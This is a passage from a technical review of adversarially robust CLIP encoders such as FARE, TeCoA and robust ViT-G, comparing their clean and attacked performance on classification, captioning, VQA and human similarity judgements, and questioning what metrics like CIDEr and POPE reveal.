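To test whether larger budgets do more harm when classes differ in fine detail, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and enlarged them again. Without their fine detail, all 12 datasets responded to the budget in almost the same way as the two CIFAR sets. This result supports the idea, but Salman and colleagues don't regard it as final proof, since resolution is only a crude measure of how much detail a task needs.

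Robustness and ordinary accuracy seem to contribute separately to transfer. Among networks trained at the same budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, with a correlation at least as strong as among ordinary networks. A robust network can therefore gain from better features but lose from lower accuracy, and the net effect depends on the dataset. The experimental design also favours robust encoders more than most tests of CLIP do, because it trains a new linear classifier that can adapt to a changed embedding. Zero-shot classification and LLaVA need the new embedding to work with components trained on the old one.

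### Better agreement with human judgements of similarity

Croce and colleagues tested how well CLIP encoders match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Each question has a reference image and two alternatives, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The encoder's answer is the alternative whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference.

The human answers came from two collections. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, object shape and the number of items. BAPPS contains 64 × 64 pixel patches with various distortions. The robust encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and none of the encoders in this table were trained on human judgements.

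| Encoder | NIGHTS, original (%) | NIGHTS, FARE (%) | NIGHTS, TeCoA (%) | BAPPS, original (%) | BAPPS, FARE (%) | BAPPS, TeCoA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |

Adversarial training improved agreement with people in every case, even on clean images. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on the reference image, the original encoders scored 0% on NIGHTS, while the FARE encoders scored between 65% and 74%.

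Croce and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, which probably carry little meaning, and emphasises robust ones. But the relabelling experiment showed that non-robust features can predict an object's class well, so a safer interpretation is that people don't use those features to judge similarity.

Further training on NIGHTS supports this interpretation. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on its human judgements without attacks, the gap almost disappeared. ViT-B/32 reached 94.8% in its original version and 95.3% in its FARE version, while ConvNeXt-B reached 95.4% and 95.3% respectively. The original encoders evidently already contained most of the information needed for these judgements, but their cosine similarities gave too much weight to other information. Adversarial training seems to have changed the weighting more than it added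 information.

The same training can therefore improve an encoder on one test and make it worse on another. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE training at 4/255 raised the ViT-L/14 encoder's score on NIGHTS by 5.5 points but lowered its average zero-shot accuracy on clean images by 12 points.

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for pose and one for faint texture. The reference picture is at (0, 0). Picture A has the same pose but a different texture, at (0, 3), and picture B has a different pose but the same texture, at (2, 0). B is closer to the reference in the original embedding, but people choose A as more similar because they hardly notice the texture. If adversarial training erases the texture coordinate, A moves to (0, 0) and becomes the closer picture, which matches people's choice. But if two breeds of dog differ only in that texture, they now have the same embedding,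 and no classifier that uses only the embedding can tell them apart.

Agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of how much an embedding retains. Croce and colleagues also used the ConvNeXt-B encoders to detect sexually explicit images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. TeCoA had scored higher than FARE on NIGHTS, but it recognised only 79.0% of the clean explicit images, compared with 92.2% for FARE and 91.6% for the original CLIP encoder. Both robust encoders had the same training budget, so the budget alone can't explain the difference between them. Croce and colleagues think FARE probably preserved more of the features needed for the search because its loss keeps its embeddings close to the original ones.

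## What robust encoders lose on downstream tasks

Adversarial training made CLIP's encoders match human judgments of image similarity more closely, but the same encoders do worse on most of the tasks people use CLIP for. This drop in performance is easy to measure on clean images but harder to explain, because the perturbation budget, the objective and the training images all affect it.

### FARE and TeCoA on clean images

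Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-L/14 encoder on the same ImageNet photographs with each objective at two budgets, then put each fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. All scores below are for clean images. SQA-I is a set of science questions with pictures, and the POPE score is the average F1 over the three ways of choosing absent objects.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
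|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, 13 datasets (%) | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 48.6 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| TextVQA (%) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| SQA-I (%) | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

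Every robust encoder scores below the original on every test, but the size of the drop varies widely. FARE trained at 4/255 keeps 92% of the original score on VQAv2, 89% on COCO, 79% on Flickr30k and 74% on TextVQA. TeCoA trained at the same budget loses more, but the tests rank in the same order, and it keeps 56% of the original score on TextVQA.

The order is the same in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and connects it to the encoder differently. With FARE at 4/255, OpenFlamingo keeps 95% of its original score on VQAv2 and 78% on TextVQA. The pattern therefore probably comes from the encoder rather than from LLaVA. A larger language model doesn't reduce the loss on TextVQA. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the same FARE encoder scores 29.0% and the original encoder scores 39.1%, so FARE again keeps 74% of the original score.

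### Which categories suffer

Robust training affects the datasets in the zero-shot average very differently. This table lists all 13, from the smallest to the largest drop under FARE at 4/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP (%) | FARE, 2/255 (%) | FARE, 4/255 (%) | TeCoA, 2/255 (%) | TeCoA, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
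| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Pet breeds | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 87.9 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
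| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |

EuroSAT accounts for almost half of FARE's total loss at 2/255. On the other twelve datasets, the average drop is 3.3 points at 2/255 and 9.1 at 4/255.

At 4/255, FARE lost 44.3 points on satellite images and 11.4 on textures, but only 2.9 on drawings. Classifying satellite images and textures depends heavily on colour and texture, while drawings have little except outlines. The encoder therefore seems to preserve shapes and broad categories better than surface detail, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it kept low-level detail and lost meaning.

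Comparing datasets by points of accuracy lost can be misleading, though. FARE's error rate at 4/255 rose from 0.7% to 4.0% on STL-10, nearly six times as many mistakes, and from 68.2% to 78.0% on aircraft, about 1.14 times as many. The datasets also differ in how similar their categories are. An image embedding of an aeroplane can move a long way before it is closer to "cat", but the names of two versions of the same Boeing have very similar text embeddings, so a small shift can change the predicted label. Fine-grained datasets could therefore lose the most points even if training distorted every embedding equally and affected no kind of detail more than another.

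### Fog and low contrast

Ordinary image corruptions help distinguish lost detail from general distortion. Malik and colleagues found that going from the mildest to the most severe contrast reduction lowered LLaVA's COCO caption score by 31% with the original encoder and by 94% with FARE. For fog, the drops were 14% and 84%.

A robust encoder should struggle with these corruptions. If contrast drops to a tenth, two neighbouring areas that differed by 40/255 now differ by 4/255, which is within the budget FARE was trained to ignore. The picture still shows the same objects, but the encoder treats much of what distinguishes them as noise. JPEG compression instead mostly discards faint detail that a robust encoder hardly uses, and under it FARE lost 8% and the original encoder lost 11%.

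Blur fits less well. It removes fine detail too, but under motion blur FARE's performance fell by 61% and the original encoder's by 22%. This may be because blur also weakens the strong edges that a robust encoder depends on.

### The budget and the objective

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training lowers average zero-shot accuracy by 5.9 points for FARE and 5.8 for TeCoA. Replacing FARE's objective with TeCoA's lowers it by 7.0 points at the smaller budget and 6.9 at the larger. In classification, the two effects are therefore additive, and the choice of objective matters slightly more than doubling the budget. The objective also matters more for COCO captioning, where doubling the budget lowers FARE's score by 7.5 points and TeCoA's by 10.1, while changing the objective lowers the score by 11.5 points at the smaller budget and 14.1 at the larger.

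At the larger training budget, FARE has higher clean scores than TeCoA without being less robust. Under attack at 4/255, it averages 32.4% in classification, compared with 31.9% for TeCoA, and 26.3 compared with 24.0 across the two captioning and two question-answering tests in LLaVA. The encoders trained at 2/255 are harder to compare because TeCoA's is clearly more robust to the 4/255 attack (27.0% against 20.5% in classification).

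FARE and TeCoA were closest in robustness on a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, which Schlarmann and colleagues trained at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Under attacks at that budget, FARE averaged 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2%. On clean images, FARE averaged 60.5% and TeCoA 53.1%, compared with 64.1% for the original encoder. FARE, which trains on squared embedding distance instead of class names, thus avoided about two-thirds of TeCoA's drop on clean images at nearly the same robustness. This would be hard to explain if squared distance were the cause of lost semantic information.

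FARE still lost 3.6 points in that test, and it lost 15.5 when the same architecture was trained at a budget of 4/255. It would lose nothing at a budget of zero, because FARE changes the encoder only in response to the attack. TeCoA would still fine-tune the encoder on ImageNet's class names, which can narrow it even without an attack.

Part of TeCoA's deficit in LLaVA may arise because its embeddings are less compatible with the language model, which was trained only on CLIP's original embeddings. At 2/255, the average squared distance between TeCoA's clean embeddings and the originals is 236.9, compared with 32.7 for FARE. But incompatibility can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the methods also appears in zero-shot classification. That task doesn't use the language model, and TeCoA trains directly against the CLIP text embeddings it does use.

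### The training images

FARE trained at 4/255 lost 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 3.3 on STL-10. The two datasets share nine of their ten categories, such as birds, ships and lorries, so the meaning of the categories can't explain the difference. CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide, while STL-10's are 96 pixels wide and came from ImageNet, which FARE was trained on. Either resolution or similarity to the training images could be responsible.

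Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, tested robust encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide. Raising FARE's budget from 1/255 to 4/255 improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.5% to 78.5% but lowered the average over 16 datasets from 51.0% to 46.2%. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained on full-size ImageNet photographs, doubling the budget lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 11.8 points. The two studies' encoders also differ in size, but the comparison suggests that robust training does less harm on images that resemble the training set.

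Their results can also be compared with those of Xing and colleagues, who trained several of the same methods on the full ImageNet. Both teams used ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255, and the averages below cover the 14 test datasets they share.

| Method | Average, Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Average, ImageNet (%) | Food, Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Food, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
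| FARE | 51.0 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 76.2 |
| TeCoA | 39.9 | 51.4 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.1 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 |

The original encoder scores nearly the same in both sets of tests, so the two look comparable. Clean accuracy is higher with the larger and sharper training collection, by 8.5 points for FARE and about 12 for each of the other two methods. On food, the gain is at least 21 points for all three. These gains are as large as many of the differences between objectives, and larger than the effect of doubling the budget in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues.

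The SAFT experiments support the claim that TeCoA depends on the training set. FARE's dependence is uncertain because its clean average in those experiments hardly changed between the two training sets. The 51.0% in the table may reflect another training setting, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, rather than the images.

FARE at 4/255 lost 21.1 points of accuracy on flowers and 6.1 on pet breeds, but its error rate roughly doubled on both. Both tasks require fine distinctions, but ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds and hardly any flower species. If a narrow training set were to blame, one would expect a larger loss on flowers, which appears in the accuracy points but not in the relative increase in errors.

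### Satellite images

Robust encoders do badly on EuroSAT whatever their objective or training set. Xing and colleagues measured accuracies of 38.3% for the original ViT-B/32, 28.7% for FARE, 27.0% for TeCoA and 23.8% for AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and captions. AdvFLYP's more varied images didn't help, though web collections may contain few satellite images. The robustness requirement itself may be the cause, because many kinds of land differ only faintly in colour and texture from above.

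The low scores don't prove that the information is gone. Jiang and colleagues propose a defence called DOC, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small calculated perturbation to each image before classifying it. On clean EuroSAT images, DOC raised the original encoder's accuracy from 42.6% to 52.9%. The perturbation can't have added information about the land, so it must have moved the embeddings so that they matched the category names better.

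Fine-tuning could do the reverse, leaving images of forests and rivers in separate groups but moving both groups away from the embeddings of their names. A new linear classifier on the frozen image embeddings, like those that Salman and colleagues fitted to robust ImageNet networks, would distinguish this from a real loss of information, which zero-shot accuracy can't do.

### Encoders with robust training at web scale

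FARE and TeCoA adversarially train an existing encoder for two epochs on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues instead took encoders that had already had far more adversarial training and connected them to LLaVA. The two largest are ViT-H, with 632 million parameters, and ViT-G, with about a billion, compared with 304 million in CLIP's ViT-L/14. Both were adversarially pretrained on web-scale data, with CLIP's frozen text encoder as the classifier, and then fine-tuned for robustness on ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

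These encoders weren't built to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, so Malik and colleagues first tested whether a simple conversion could line them up. They fitted a matrix W on ImageNet pictures to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\| W\phi_{\text{robust}}(x) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_ref is the original CLIP encoder, φ_robust is the robust one, and 𝔼 is the average over the images. Both encoders stay frozen. Zero-shot classification then compares the converted embeddings with CLIP's text embeddings, under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack at 1/255.

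The two large encoders kept between 40% and 85% accuracy, depending on the dataset. Smaller encoders with robust training on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on every dataset. The ranges overlap, but the large encoders did significantly better in the direct comparison. This test used squared embedding distance to connect a robust encoder to CLIP's text embeddings, and the combined model could still recognise objects and actions by name. The test didn't cover reading or fine-grained categories other than pet breeds.

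Malik and colleagues then followed the usual LLaVA procedure with each robust encoder, training a new projection and fine-tuning the existing language model together. FARE, in contrast, had to be compatible with language components trained for the original CLIP. The scores in the next table are for clean images. The ordinary ViT-L had no adversarial training.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Language side trained for it | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
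|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Yes | 126.5 | 85.9 | 44.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | No | 117.3 | 68.1 | 33.4 |
| Robust ViT-H, web and ImageNet | Yes | 108.4 | 59.8 | 25.1 |
| Robust ViT-G, web and ImageNet | Yes | 110.4 | 65.2 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary ViT-L, ImageNet | Yes | 106.5 | 59.1 | 11.2 |
| Robust ViT-B, ImageNet | Yes | 77.3 | 31.3 | 9.8 |
| Robust ViT-G and original CLIP together | Yes | 125.9 | 84.3 | 46.2 |

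Under attack at 4/255, ViT-G scored 76.6 on COCO, more than twice FARE's 35.1. Its clean COCO score was seven points lower than FARE's, but its clean POPE score was higher, at 82.9 against 77.7 for FARE and 86.3 for the original encoder. The comparison isn't like for like, because ViT-G is bigger, saw far more data and had a language side trained to use it. Even so, a budget of 4/255 evidently doesn't determine how much performance an encoder must lose, since ViT-G, with more training and capacity, was both more robust than FARE and better at checking which objects were present.

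Reading text in images is the exception. ViT-G scored 24.3% on TextVQA, little more than half the original CLIP's 44.1% and well below FARE's 33.4%. ViT-G's specially trained language component should have been an advantage, so it can't explain the gap with FARE.

The ordinary ViT-L's results show that robustness can't be the only cause either. This model wasn't trained to resist attacks and nearly matched ViT-G on COCO, but it scored only 11.2% on TextVQA. It was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet, and object labels do little to teach an encoder to read. CLIP learned from captions, which sometimes repeat the words in a picture, and FARE kept much of CLIP's reading ability by staying close to it. ViT-G's pretraining also used text, but its final stage was ImageNet classification. Malik and colleagues don't report TextVQA scores from before that stage, so it is unclear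 whether ViT-G never learned to read well or lost the ability later.

Adding the original CLIP encoder alongside ViT-G raised the TextVQA score to 46.2%. A LLaVA language model can evidently use information about text when an encoder supplies it, so ViT-G's low score must come mainly from the encoder. Adding CLIP also brought back its vulnerability to attacks. Under a single, weaker attack at 4/255, the COCO score was 93.2 with ViT-G alone and 18.1 with both encoders.

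ViT-G shared FARE's weakness to low contrast. Its caption score fell by 96% between the mildest and most severe contrast reductions, although its training never compared embeddings by squared distance. Fog lowered the score by 57%, compared with 84% for FARE, and Gaussian noise lowered it slightly less than it lowered the original CLIP's. Larger-scale training seems to have made ViT-G much better at handling damaged pictures without removing its dependence on strong contrast.

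### What captions can't reveal

CIDEr rewards matching sequences of words, so some errors of content cost very little. Schlarmann and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA with the original encoder wrote "Two horses standing in the snow" and with FARE "A horse standing in the snow". Suppose a human caption is the same as the first. After CIDEr reduces the words to their stems, the second caption still matches:

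- 5 of its 6 single words
- 4 of its 5 two-word sequences
- 3 of its 4 three-word sequences
- 2 of its 3 four-word sequences

The missing word, "two", is also common enough to carry little weight. The caption "Two dogs standing in the snow" would miss more of the longer sequences and a more distinctive word. CIDEr therefore penalises the wrong animal more than the wrong number. An encoder could lose much of its ability to count and still get good caption scores.

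Captions can also make an encoder look worse than it is, since a caption may leave out something that the embedding contains. For one clean photograph, the caption from LLaVA with FARE described a woman playing tennis and about to hit the ball, but left out what she was wearing. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the same photograph, the caption mentioned her pink shirt, so the encoder could evidently still represent the shirt's colour.

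Individual captions don't consistently preserve low-level features better than meaning, or the reverse. With the FARE encoder, "a white and red bus" became just "a bus", which keeps the object but drops the colours. A pink hat became "a pink mitten", where the colour is right and the object is wrong. Single examples like these could be chosen to support either side.

Human captions also limit what CIDEr can measure, because people rarely describe everything in a picture. A caption such as "a cup and a plate on a table" can score well whichever side the cup is on. A language model can guess common details, such as tracks under a train, without evidence from the encoder. A high CIDEr score therefore shows that the system mentioned what people usually mention, but it does not show that the encoder represented each item.

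### Other gaps in the tests

POPE is better at isolating objects, but its F1 score falls both when a model reports an object that is absent and when it misses one that is present. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does, but in two of their four published examples, LLaVA with TeCoA missed an object that was there. Without separate precision and recall figures, the size of each problem is unknown. The drop in F1 is still serious, because FARE at 4/255 retains only about half of the original encoder's lead over a model that always answers "yes".

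SQA-I has the opposite problem. The language model may be able to answer many of its questions without the picture, because each comes with a written explanation of the concept. LLaVA scored 62.3% with FARE at 4/255 and 64.5% with the original encoder, and Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that robust training with FARE doesn't harm LLaVA's reasoning. But they don't report a score with the pictures removed, so the small difference could mean that the encoder retained the necessary information or that the questions hardly required it.

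PCAM distorts the averages. The task is to detect whether a tissue slide contains a tumour, and the original encoder's accuracy of 52.0% is barely above chance, so robust training had almost no above-chance accuracy to remove. Under attack at 4/255, FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.2%, within a fraction of a point of its accuracy on clean slides, probably because it gives nearly every slide the same label and the attack can't change that. FARE trained at 2/255 scored 17.2% under the same attack. PCAM therefore contributes 2.5 of the 11.9 points between the two encoders' average robust accuracy, although neither can recognise tumours.

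None of these tests measures counting or spatial relations separately. VQAv2 includes questions about number, but Schlarmann et al. and Malik et al. report only overall accuracy. A direct test would check whether a simple classifier can tell apart the embeddings of paired images that differ only in the number or position of objects.

Segmentation depends on the vectors for individual patches, which FARE's loss doesn't compare, so a good average zero-shot score is weak evidence of how well a FARE encoder supports segmentation. Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks were good starting points for locating objects, but they retrained the networks for that task. Schlarmann and colleagues left perception-related tasks to future work. Training the same small segmentation network on frozen patch vectors from the original, FARE and TeCoA encoders would measure how much local information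 each encoder keeps, without a language model that could compensate for missing visual information.
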